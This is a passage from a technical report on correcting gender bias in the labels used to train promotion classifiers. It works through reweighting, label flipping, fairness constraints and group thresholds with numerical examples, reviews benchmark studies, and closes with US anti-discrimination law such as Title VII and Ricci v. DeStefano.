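Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive their weights from an explicit assumption about how the decisions were made. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal rates for men and women, and that the decision-makers wanted to be accurate but had a certain amount of bias. The recorded labels are then assumed to be as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

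From this they derive a formula for the true labels. For a person with features x and a label y,

P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) × e^(λ × c(x, y))

Here c describes how giving this person this label affects the fairness condition, λ is an unknown number that reflects the strength of the bias, and ∝ means "proportional to". If the condition is equal selection rates, the formula means that the true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds multiplied by one constant for women and another for men.

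Jiang and Nachum then prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones. Among people with identical features, giving more weight to those the board promoted changes the mix of labels in the same way as relabelling some of the others as promoted. The weights also make some kinds of people count for more in training, but this stops mattering if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data.

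"Enough" can mean a great deal of data. Under their general guarantee, halving the maximum error of a model with ten features could take about 17 million times as many records. This is a worst case, and they prove a much better guarantee for data with a simpler underlying structure.

Nobody knows λ in advance, so the algorithm finds it by trial and error. It trains a model with equal weights and compares women's average score with the overall average. If women's average is lower, it gives promoted women slightly more weight and unpromoted women slightly less, retrains the model, and checks again. If f is the factor by which the weights multiply women's odds of promotion, promoted women get a weight of f/(1 + f), unpromoted women get 1/(1 + f), and men keep a weight of 0.5.

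| f | Weight of promoted women | Weight of unpromoted women | Score of ready women | Women's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Men's average score at the example firm stays at 0.4, and women's reaches it when f is 6, so the algorithm stops there. Ready men and women now both score 0.8, and the ranking no longer favours men. Kamiran and Calders' formula gives an f of 2.67 because it uses only the totals in the records, whereas this algorithm raises f until the gap in the model's scores closes. If the firm compared recommendations at a threshold of 0.5 instead of average scores, the algorithm would stop as soon as f passed 1.5, when ready women would still score well below ready men.

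The algorithm succeeds here even though the example firm violates its assumption that bias only multiplies the odds by a constant. Under that assumption, a board would never pass over anyone certain to be ready, because infinite odds multiplied by a constant are still infinite. The example firm's board passes over 60% of such women. The corrected score of 0.8 therefore reflects how the board treats ready men rather than the women's actual readiness, which is 1.

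The mismatch does more harm when files are less informative. Suppose some people's files show only a 50% chance that they are ready. The board would promote 40% of these men and 20% of these women, and closing that gap takes a factor of 2.67. For people who are certain to be ready, closing the gap takes a factor of 6. An algorithm that uses one factor for all women therefore can't close both gaps.

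Jiang and Nachum compared their method with three alternatives on five standard datasets. When the aim was equal selection rates, their method left the smallest gap on all five. On the census income data, their measure of the gap fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The error rate rose much more on a dataset about crime in American communities, from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so it is unclear how many of the errors are real mistakes.

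Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took a well-known collection of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An uncorrected model identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. Their method raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. But the algorithm's target was the true share of 2s, 10%. An employer would need to know what share of women were really ready for promotion, or at least that this share was the same as for men.

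### Judging women by the men's standard

FairLabel, from Sengamedu and Pham at Amazon, doesn't require equal readiness. Applied to promotion, it would work as follows:

1. Train a model on the men's records only.
2. Use it to score the women.
3. Find the women whom the board passed over but the model would promote, and change their labels to "promoted".
4. Combine the women's new labels with the men's original ones, and train the final model on the result.

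This assumes that the board judged men reasonably well, and that a given file means the same thing whether it belongs to a man or a woman.

At the example firm, a model trained on men scores every ready person 0.8. FairLabel therefore flips the labels of all 300 ready women whom the board did not promote. Every flip is correct, but the promotion rate in the records is now 50% for women and 40% for men. A model that uses gender would score ready women 1 and ready men 0.8, and women would get 500 of the 600 posts.

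FairLabel overcorrects because it treats an 80% chance of promotion as a certainty. The board passed over one in five ready men, and their labels stay as they are. Flipping a random 200 of the 300 women would have matched the men's rate. Sengamedu and Pham suggest adjusting the model's threshold until the selection-rate ratio is close to 1. That doesn't help here because all the ready women have the same score, so any threshold flips either all of them or none.

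They also describe an optional extra step for decisions that were too generous to the favoured group. It trains a model on women's records and cancels the promotions of men whom that model would reject. At the example firm, a model trained on the women's original labels would give ready people a score of 0.4, so the step would cancel all 400 of the men's promotions. With the women's corrected labels, it would cancel none.

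Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on synthetic data, where they could record which labels they had biased. Its correct flip rate was 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary model trained on everyone. This rate seems to be the share of biased labels that each method restored, not the share of its flips that were right.

In the same experiments, the rate of incorrect flips was higher for FairLabel (20.0%) than for the ordinary model (11.5%). The paper calls this figure the "missed flip rate" but discusses it as the rate of incorrect flips. The second reading makes more sense, because if the figure measured missed flips, FairLabel's correct and missed flips would add up to more than 100%.

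If 20.0% is the share of correct negative labels that FairLabel changed, it is a serious problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women deserve promotion, and a board wrongly passes over 100 of them. FairLabel would correct about 87 of those 100 labels, but it would also mark as promoted about 100 of the 500 women who didn't deserve it, so more than half of its changes would be mistakes.

On real datasets, Sengamedu and Pham could measure whether the gap shrank, but not how many of the labels they flipped had been wrong. For the census income data, the ratio of women's to men's rates rose from 0.31 to 0.67. For the COMPAS reoffending data, which they split by race, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 1.16, past equality.

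### The same correction at a fair firm

A method that fixes biased labels may damage accurate ones. The firm described earlier with 500 ready men, 250 ready women and a fair board has no label bias, but its promotion totals match the example firm's. Kamiran and Calders' formula therefore gives both firms the same weights.

The table shows the scores that each correction would produce for ready people at the two firms, in a model that uses gender.

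| | Example firm, men | Example firm, women | Fair-board firm, men | Fair-board firm, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reweighting | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Massaging | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Jiang and Nachum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | approaches 1 |
| FairLabel | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

At the fair-board firm, all four corrections rank every ready woman above every ready man. Massaging also has to relabel 50 unready women as promoted, because the board passed over only 50 ready ones. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm never reaches its target, because only a quarter of the women are ready and their average score can't reach the men's 0.4 however much weight the promoted women get.

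An analyst who has the course records can tell the two firms apart. Women who passed the course were promoted half as often as such men at the example firm, and equally often at the fair-board firm. Favier and colleagues provide a more general test. They assume that men and women are equally likely to be ready, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on gender and readiness. The records then limit what the shared readiness rate can be:

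1 − P(not promoted) / highest rate of non-promotion ≤ readiness rate ≤ P(promoted) / highest rate of promotion

The "highest" rates are those among people of the same gender with identical features. At the example firm, the board promoted 80% of the men who passed the course and none of the other men, which came to 40% of all men. The men's readiness rate must therefore be between 40% and 50%. The same calculation for women gives 20% to 50%. The ranges overlap, so equal readiness is possible. At the fair-board firm, the women's range is 20% to 25%, which doesn't overlap with the men's, so the test rules out equal readiness. An employer could usefully run this check before any correction that forces equal rates.

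Records that pass the test can still fit a range of readiness rates. The example firm's records fit the true rate of 50%, but they fit 40% equally well. If the rate were 40%, the course would be a less reliable guide, only 400 of the 500 people of each gender who passed it would be ready, and the board would have judged every man correctly. FairLabel would be wrong about 100 of its 300 flips. Favier and colleagues prove that several different biases can produce the same records, so choosing between them takes outside information or an assumption.

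*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has analysts specify how they think bias changed the labels, and training takes this into account. At the example firm, an analyst might specify that the board promotes 80% of ready men and 40% of ready women. Dividing the observed promotion rates by these figures gives everyone who passed the course a readiness of 1, which is correct. If the analyst instead assumed that the board promotes 50% of ready women, their readiness would come out as 0.8. In tests with artificial label bias, the method came close to its best-case benchmark, but an employer would need a source for the assumed rates, such as outside assessors who reread a sample of old files.

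*GFLC* (2025) addresses a harder kind of error, where the chance of a wrong label also depends on a person's features. This is more realistic for promotion, since a board may be fair to women in some jobs and not in others. But the method is also designed to equalize selection rates, so it could cause the same problem at a firm where men and women are not equally ready.

### Tests with known labels

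Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) give the best recent comparison of these methods in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They started with real student records in which male and female pass rates differed very little, and treated the pass/fail labels as fair. They then lowered the male students' marks by varying amounts, so that some who had passed now counted as failing. They trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones.

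Reweighting mostly helped, but several other methods did better, and it sometimes made the models less accurate when the bias was severe. Massaging, which changes some of the labels, almost always narrowed the gap between male and female students, but had mixed effects on accuracy. Leaving gender out was often among the best options. That result probably wouldn't hold for many employers, because the original pass rates were nearly equal and the records seem to have contained only weak proxies for gender.

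Reweighting did much better when records were missing than when labels were wrong. If an employer had lost half of its promoted women's files at random, the odds of promotion among the remaining women would be half what they should be, whatever their features. Doubling the weight of each remaining promoted woman's file would fix that exactly. But a board that passes over ready women changes the odds by different amounts for different people, as the factors of 2.67 and 6 at the example firm show.

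Massaging, by contrast, could do serious harm when records were missing. In one scenario, weaker members of the disadvantaged group were less likely to appear in the data, much as less qualified women may be less likely to apply for promotion. This made the group's pass rate in the records too high. Massaging can only raise that rate further, so it produced models that strongly favoured the group. An employer whose records cover only applicants should be particularly wary of this.

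Legast and colleagues also compared the results on the fair labels with what an analyst would have concluded from the biased labels alone. On one online course, massaging and leaving gender out looked good against the biased labels, but both had lost a lot of accuracy against the fair ones. Two methods that adjust uncertain decisions after training looked poor against the biased labels but performed best against the fair ones. An employer that picks a correction by testing it on its own held-out records may well pick the wrong one.

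*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reached a similar result with simulated loan data. Accuracy fell steadily as the gender bias in the recorded repayments grew. The only effective remedies among those it compared were leaving out gender and equalising selection rates after training.

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the bias themselves, usually a simple one that treated everyone in a group alike. According to *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, simulated labels are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. The student dataset mentioned earlier is meant to address this by pairing people's guesses with actual results. However, Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, describe the people who made its biased decisions as biased against men, so it doesn't include the kind of bias at issue here. No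 comparable dataset seems to exist for promotion.

### Changing the features instead of the labels

A newer approach keeps the biased labels but restricts what the model can learn from them. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) argue that reweighting and similar corrections rest on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels. They instead ask experts to list everything that should count in a decision, then train the model only on those criteria. At the example firm, this would produce the model that uses only the internal course. That model recommends all the ready men and women even though its labels are biased.

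Islev and colleagues tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions staff had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then added points to men's scores and subtracted the same number from women's, on average up to 2.5 points each way, and trained models on the altered scores.

Models trained on ordinary embeddings of the application documents passed on the bias. When each model admitted the top 20% of applicants, women's share of places fell to almost zero at the highest level of bias. Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender did not fully solve the problem, because a separate model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 0.81.

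For the alternative, Islev and colleagues worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work experience and the strength of each recommendation. A language model then scored every application on each measure. A model trained on these scores admitted the most women and the best-qualified group of students at every level of bias, and the gender balance of its admissions stayed fairly stable. Adding the ordinary embeddings made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the original ones.

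This is a promising result, but the bias in the experiment was easier to deal with than an employer's is likely to be. It affected only the final scores, not the application documents. Of the 396 measures, 335 concerned academic performance, mostly grades and courses that different teachers had recorded over several years. An employer would have to rely much more on reviews and ratings by the managers whose judgement is in question.

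Biased labels can also distort the weight a model gives each legitimate measure. In an example from Islev and colleagues, if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. A promotion classifier could undervalue mentoring or committee work for the same reason, although an employer could at least see those weights and ask its experts whether they make sense.

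## Do fairness constraints and group-specific thresholds remove the bias?

A fairness constraint restricts the model without changing the records. If the board overlooked ready women more or less at random, requiring equal true positive rates can lead to the right recommendations at the example firm. This constraint also works at the fair-board firm, where reweighting and label correction favoured women too much. Requiring equalized odds can instead make a model recommend people who aren't ready. These constraints don't help much when the board's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

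### Building the constraint into training

Constrained training penalises unequal results as well as errors. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), such methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because training optimises for both at once.

The reductions method, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018, works with almost any way of training a model. Suppose the example firm wants equal true positive rates. The method looks for the model that minimises

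errors + λ × (men's true positive rate − women's true positive rate)

where an error is a disagreement with a recorded label and λ is the price of the gap. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Train an ordinary model, with λ at 0.
2. Measure the gap. If men's rate is higher, raise λ, and if women's is higher, lower it.
3. Convert the penalty into a cost for each record. The firm's board promoted 200 women and 400 men, so recommending a promoted woman earns a credit of λ/200 and recommending a promoted man costs an extra λ/400.
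4. Retrain with these costs, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the gap is small enough.
5. Keep the models from all the rounds, and choose among them by lottery for each recommendation.

The name comes from step 4, which reduces a constrained problem to ordinary training on weighted records.

The example firm's gender model starts by recommending all 500 ready men and no women, a gap of 1. The board promoted only 200 of the 500 ready women, so recommending them all as well would remove 200 errors and add 300. That is a net increase of 100 errors, which is worthwhile once λ passes 100. Closing the gap by dropping the men would add a net 300 errors, so it isn't worthwhile until λ passes 300. When λ is between 100 and 300, the model recommends every ready person.

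The training penalties depend on gender, but the finished model need not take gender as an input. The proxy model, which uses only the internal course and career breaks, starts with a gap of 0.4. Adding the 300 ready people who have taken a break closes the gap but increases total errors by 20, so it is worthwhile when λ is above 50.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training pairs a predictor, which scores employees, with an adversary, which guesses each employee's gender from the score. Training alternates between them. The adversary learns to guess better, then the predictor learns to match the recorded labels while making the adversary's guesses worse. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores contain no information about gender.

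At the example firm, the gender model gives ready men a score of 0.8, ready women 0.4 and everyone else 0. From these scores, an adversary would identify the gender of every ready person and half of the others, so it would be right 75% of the time. If the predictor gave every ready person 0.6, the adversary would be right only half the time. This would raise the predictor's total log loss from about 587 to 673, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that increase.

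A variant aims for equalized odds by also giving the adversary the recorded label. When the labels are biased, this penalizes correct scores. The board passed over 100 ready men and 300 ready women, all with a score of 0.6. An adversary that always predicted "woman" for this group would be right 75% of the time, so the penalty would push the predictor away from the correct scores. Training the adversary only on people the board promoted avoids this problem and aims for equal true positive rates.

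Adversarial training is also less flexible than reductions. A popular implementation requires neural networks, so *Reranking individuals* (2024) used them in all its experiments.

### Setting a threshold for each gender

Hardt and colleagues, who defined equal opportunity and equalized odds, also proposed a way to achieve them without retraining the model. An analyst uses the model's scores to calculate the true and false positive rates for men and for women at every possible threshold. For equal opportunity, the analyst then finds the pairs of thresholds that give men and women the same true positive rate, and keeps the pair with the fewest errors. For the gender model, thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women would satisfy equal opportunity, because they select everyone who is ready for promotion.

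Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and there may be no pair of thresholds that achieves both. The method therefore changes some recommendations at random, with probabilities chosen to keep errors as low as possible.

The table shows what the model would recommend under each constraint if it used gender and the internal course and the analyst chose the option with the fewest errors against the records. The right answer is 500 men and 500 women at the example firm, and 500 men and 250 women at the fair-board firm.

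| Constraint | Example firm | Fair-board firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 men, 0 women | 500 men, 250 women |
| Equal true positive rates | 500 men, 500 women | 500 men, 250 women |
| Equal selection rates | 500 men, 500 women | 250 men, 250 women |
| Equalized odds | 625 men, 500 women | 500 men, 333 women |

Only equal true positive rates give the right answer at both firms. Equal selection rates leave out 250 ready men at the fair-board firm, where fewer women are ready.

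Equalized odds fails at both firms. Recommending every ready person at the example firm gives a true positive rate of 1 for both men and women, but false positive rates of 0.167 for men and 0.375 for women. To equalise the false positive rates with the fewest errors, the method adds 125 unready men at random. At the fair-board firm, it adds about 83 unready women for the same reason.

If the firm has only 600 posts, it can keep the true positive rates equal by promoting the same share of ready men as of ready women. A lottery within each group would give 300 posts to each gender at the example firm, and 400 to men and 200 to women at the fair-board firm.

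Setting thresholds by gender requires using each candidate's gender when making the decision. Whether an employer may lawfully do this is separate from whether it removes the bias.

### Blum and Stangl's theorem

The example firm's result is a case of a more general theorem. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, a fairness constraint can make a model trained only on biased labels more accurate about the truth. Under those conditions, of all the models with equal true positive rates across groups, the one with the fewest errors on the biased records is also the best model for the true labels.

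Applied to promotion, their version of label bias works as follows. The men's labels are accurate. For each woman who merited promotion, the board wrongly records a 0 with probability ν, whatever else is in her file. Even the best possible model is wrong about a share η of people, because files don't reveal everything, and η is the same for men and women. The best model would also recommend the same share of each. If women are a share r of the records, the theorem holds when

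(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The first term measures how strongly the men's records favour recommending people whom the best model would pick. The second measures the same for the women's records and becomes negative when the bias is severe. Because the constraint links the two groups, the men's records can outweigh the women's. If women are at most a third of the records and η is below a quarter, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

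The example firm doesn't quite fit, because its board also passes over 20% of the ready men, but a direct count shows the same mechanism. With equal true positive rates, a model has to recommend the same share of ready men and ready women. Recommending them reduces its errors as long as the board promoted more than half of all ready people, and here it promoted 600 out of 1,000.

Suppose the firm instead had 4,000 women, half of them ready, and the board still promoted 40% of the ready ones. The board would then have promoted 1,200 of the 2,500 ready people. That is less than half, so the constrained model would recommend nobody. The method is therefore less reliable in professions where most employees are women.

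Equal true positive rates work because the board's mistakes are random, so the women it promoted are a representative sample of all the ready women. But the people labeled 0 include many ready women, which distorts the false positive rates. Blum and Stangl prove that equalized odds can't recover the best model under this kind of label bias.

They also call equal selection rates inadequate, which seems too harsh when the only problem is wrong labels. Their worked example involves missing records. If half of the example firm's 500 ready women were missing from the data, a correct model would recommend a third of the remaining women and half of the men, so requiring equal rates would rule it out. But wrong labels don't change how many women are in the data or how many of them a model recommends. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*,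 later worked out exact conditions under which requiring equal selection rates also leads to the best model, and the example firm meets them.

Reweighting can recover the best model when labels are wrong, but it may fail when records are missing too. Suppose a firm has 1,000 women, of whom 250 are ready for promotion, and it promotes 125 of those 250. It has also lost the files of 500 unready women. The remaining records show that it promoted 125 of 500 women, or 25%. If it also promoted 25% of men, reweighting by group totals would change nothing, and ready women would score 0.5, exactly the usual threshold. Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal true positive rates can still work here, because those rates don't depend on how many unready women are in the data.

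### Where real promotions break the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that a board overlooks ready women at random. Suppose the example firm's board promotes 200 of the 250 ready women with unbroken service and none of the 250 who have taken a career break, so its totals are the same as before. A model that recommends all the ready men and only the ready women with unbroken service would have a true positive rate of 1 for both genders. It would satisfy the constraint but leave out half of the ready women. The women with career breaks don't count towards the true positive rate because the board promoted none of them.

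Requiring equal true positive rates changes nothing when the board follows biased ratings, because a model that uses those ratings already meets the requirement when measured against the recorded promotion decisions.

The theorem also requires files to be equally informative about men and women. Suppose 100 of the 500 ready women had never taken the internal course. Recommending everyone who passed it might still be the best available rule, but it would include all the ready men and only 80% of the ready women. That would violate the constraint, so the firm would have to recommend some women who probably weren't ready or leave out some men who were.

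By contrast, the theorem's assumption of equal readiness may matter less than it seems. Fewer women than men are ready at the fair-board firm, but the constraint still works there because the course identifies everyone who is ready.

Promotion also tends to involve several stages. Suppose the example firm's managers nominate 40% of ready women and the board promotes 40% of those nominated, so that only 80 ready women are promoted, while 80% of ready men are still promoted. Recommending every ready person would now produce 520 errors against the records, compared with 480 for recommending nobody, so the constrained model would recommend nobody. Sharma and Deshpande show more generally that the conditions for recovery get harder to meet as bias builds up over stages.

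Sharma and Deshpande also extend the theorem to data where some people's files are much clearer than others', by letting the model decline to judge uncertain cases. An employer could have its board decide those cases, but the board's bias caused the problem. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that their models of bias are too simple to represent real bias.

### Adjusted scores and differential prediction

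Personnel psychologists object to fairness constraints for a different reason. They usually consider a selection test biased if the same score predicts different performance for different groups, which they call differential prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* that constraining a model to reduce group differences in selection rates creates differential prediction, unless an unconstrained model would already meet the constraint.

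The proof assumes that the model can't see a candidate's group when it makes a prediction. The best model that meets the constraint then ranks people by

expected performance + λ × chance of belonging to the disadvantaged group

where λ is again the price of the gap. In effect, the model guesses each person's group and awards a bonus for the guess.

The proxy model shows how this would work for gender, with promotion in place of performance. Women are 36% of the ready people with unbroken service and 83% of those who have taken a break. With λ at 0.4, the scores become

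unbroken service: 0.657 + 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.8

career break: 0.467 + 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.8

If the firm fills 600 posts by lottery among people with this score, men and women get about 300 each. But women with unbroken service get only about 150 posts under the adjusted ranking, compared with about 214 under the original. Their careers look more like men's, so the adjustment gives them a smaller bonus.

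Zhang and colleagues studied race rather than gender. In one set of simulations, when they required the minority's selection rate to be at least 0.7 times the majority's, more than 20% of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have chosen were no longer selected. The correlation between scores and job performance also fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. About 90% of 4,320 simulation runs showed statistically significant differential prediction, which also appeared in real data from pre-employment tests at a Fortune 500 company.

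The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the criterion, the measure of success that the model predicts, is correct. Among ready candidates with a score of 0.8 at the example firm, the board promoted 80% of the men and 40% of the women. All of these candidates are ready, so the difference comes from the labels, but on a standard test for differential prediction the score would appear to overrate women. When a criterion understates women's merit, a model that treats equally ready men and women alike must show differential prediction when tested against that criterion.

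This reply doesn't show that a given adjustment is right. At the fair-board firm, men and women who passed the course were equally likely to be promoted, so a score that put the women higher would overrate them. An employer with a trustworthy criterion, such as sales against centrally set goals, should take differential prediction seriously. An employer that has only its board's decisions can't tell whether the fault it has found is in the model or the board.

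The same problem affects another experiment in the article, in which Hickman and colleagues trained models on a company's screening decisions about 2,501 job applicants. They duplicated records or created artificial ones to even out the selection rates of racial groups in the training data. This slightly reduced both the racial differences in the models' recommendations and the models' accuracy. But accuracy meant agreement with the company's screeners, so some of the loss may have come from no longer copying their mistakes.

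### Large comparisons of methods

Recent comparisons suggest that fairness constraints and group-specific thresholds are unreliable unless analysts test them carefully on the data at hand. None of the comparisons below used promotion records.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested group thresholds on 21 combinations of model and dataset, from criminal justice to student results. Thresholds meant to equalise selection rates narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was under 5 points.

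The five failures with large gaps had ordinary causes. Four disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth, on 395 students' maths results, came from choosing thresholds on the same records that had trained the model, a random forest. The gap between male and female students grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but shrank to 0.7 points when Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores for those students were a poor guide to its scores for anyone else. This matters for promotion because random forests are popular there.

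Equal rates can also hide a large change in how many people a model selects. In data on consumer loans, one model initially predicted that under 4% of borrowers would default. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Part of the increase came from Narla's test setup, because Narla also chose the thresholds to improve a different measure of accuracy. A promotion classifier could similarly achieve a selection-rate ratio of 1 by recommending far more people than the employer can promote.

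*FairSelect* (2026), which used synthetic and clinical data, found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and many had no benefit or widened gaps between subgroups. Combinations of methods did better. But the more combinations an employer tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance, so the employer would need to confirm the result on fresh records.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested models against an unusually good standard, an audit study of age discrimination in hiring, in which researchers sent employers matched applications that differed in age. Some models seemed fair by the usual measures after resampling had equalised the groups' hiring rates, but had a disparity of about 10% when measured against the audit study. Nobody can send fictional employees through a real promotion round, so employers would need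 another source of unbiased comparisons.

For image-based models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that a carefully tuned ordinary model often matched methods designed for fairness, and that no method was best on every dataset. Part of a fairness constraint's apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing it with a badly tuned model.

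*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the promotion case because it used tables of personal data. Chen, Li and colleagues applied eight methods, including adversarial training, reweighting and Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method, to tasks such as predicting income and credit risk. In tasks with a single protected characteristic, such as sex or race, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and the advantaged group's fell in 52%.

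Adversarial training was the least dependable of the eight methods for the disadvantaged group. It significantly lowered that group's selection rate in 4 of 32 tasks, while reweighting and the equalized odds method never did. On average, it raised the group's rate by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for reweighting and 4.4 for the equalized odds method.

Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as zero-sum and worry that it will provoke resistance. They suggest applying corrections only to the disadvantaged group, which raised the overall selection rate by just 0.01 on average. For 2,000 employees, that would mean 20 extra promotions. If the number of posts is fixed, any gain for women still means fewer posts for men.

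The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of cases. This could mean that the methods favoured unqualified people, but biased labels would produce the same result, as they do at the example firm.

An older comparison shows that this ambiguity matters. Defrance and colleagues used student data labelled with both biased guesses and real outcomes. They found that methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the real outcomes.

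### Who loses under a gender quota

Filling a fixed share of posts from each gender can harm another disadvantaged group. Suppose the example firm has 800 posts, and its model ranks ready people with unbroken service above those who have taken a break. All 700 people with unbroken service get a post, and a lottery among the other 300 fills the last 100. About 17 of the 50 ready men who have taken a break get a post. If the firm instead reserves 400 posts for each gender, men with unbroken service take all of the men's posts, and the men who took a break, who were already at a disadvantage, get none.

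*Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) shows this effect in several real datasets. One covers the wages of 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago, where men and full-time workers were more common in the best-paid positions. A simulated quota for women made part-time men even rarer in those positions. In a database of 80,210 scientists, a quota for women in citation rankings would have reduced the share of men outside the United States, who were already underrepresented, and made American women overrepresented.

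These simulations describe who would appear at the top of a ranking, but do not measure whether they deserved to. Smirnov and colleagues also built a theoretical model in which everyone's true quality is known. In this model, a quota can lower the average quality of the people selected if the original bias is against a behaviour associated with women, rather than against women as such. For example, if a board penalises career breaks, a quota would help women who had never taken a break, and so had never been penalised, partly at the expense of men who had. Correcting the penalty itself would address the bias more directly, if the employer knew that it was the cause.

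### What researchers have tried on promotion records

No published study seems to have tested the reductions method, adversarial training or group thresholds on real promotion records. The closest test is the quality-diversity search on the public company dataset, which kept only models whose selection-rate ratios fell within a chosen range. This lowered accuracy by about four points. The study of Italian professors used DEMV to edit the training data instead of constraining the model, and RAND demonstrated its correction tool on simulated promotions.

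Applying group thresholds to the full company dataset would probably reveal little, because its promotion rates for men and women are nearly equal and Narla's results suggest that thresholds could widen such a small gap. A more useful experiment would follow Legast and colleagues' approach to student records. Researchers could relabel some promoted women as 0, train a model under each constraint, and test it on the original labels. Changing the labels at random in one version and mainly for women with short service in another could show how much the success of equal true positive rates depends on the board's mistakes being random.

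## Which of these corrections may an employer lawfully use?

In both the United States and the European Union, an employer may generally measure gender bias in a promotion classifier and remove features unrelated to the job. Separate thresholds for men and women are almost certainly unlawful in the United States and very risky in the EU. American lawyers disagree about whether reweighting and label correction are lawful, since both use gender during training but can leave it out of the finished model. No court seems to have ruled on a promotion classifier corrected by either method.

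### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main American law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers companies, universities and civilian government jobs. Courts have generally held that it doesn't protect uniformed members of the armed forces, so it doesn't apply to military promotion boards.

Title VII prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of their sex. The example firm's gender model does this explicitly, since it scores ready men 0.8 and ready women 0.4. The firm couldn't defend the model by showing that gender helps predict promotion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but ruled that an employer may not charge them more for their pensions for that reason.

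Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without adequate justification. A claim has three steps:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

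The proxy model, which uses career breaks, recommends 45% of men and 25% of women, so a woman it ranked low could probably get past the first step. At the second step, the firm might show that the model predicts past promotions well, but that is evidence of how the board made decisions, not of who can do the job. At the third step, she could point to the model without career breaks, which recommends men and women at the same rate.

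An employer can't justify an unfair screen by pointing to fair final results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which concerned an examination for supervisors, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII guarantees each individual the chance to compete on job-related criteria. If the example firm let the proxy model choose which files its board sees, it couldn't defend the screen just by having the board promote equal numbers of men and women afterwards.

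### The ban on adjusting scores

In *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1983), a federal district court considered a state agency's decision to raise minority candidates' scores on an examination for prison captains. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. The ban, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), applies to "employment related tests" used to select people for jobs or promotion. Employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of sex.

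Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women fit that description almost exactly. Rejecting a man with a score of 0.4 and accepting a woman with the same score would be disparate treatment even if an employer persuaded a court that a classifier's score isn't a "test" because nobody sits an examination.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took examinations for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant examination, 25 of the 43 white candidates and 6 of the 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued.

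In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in pass rates isn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

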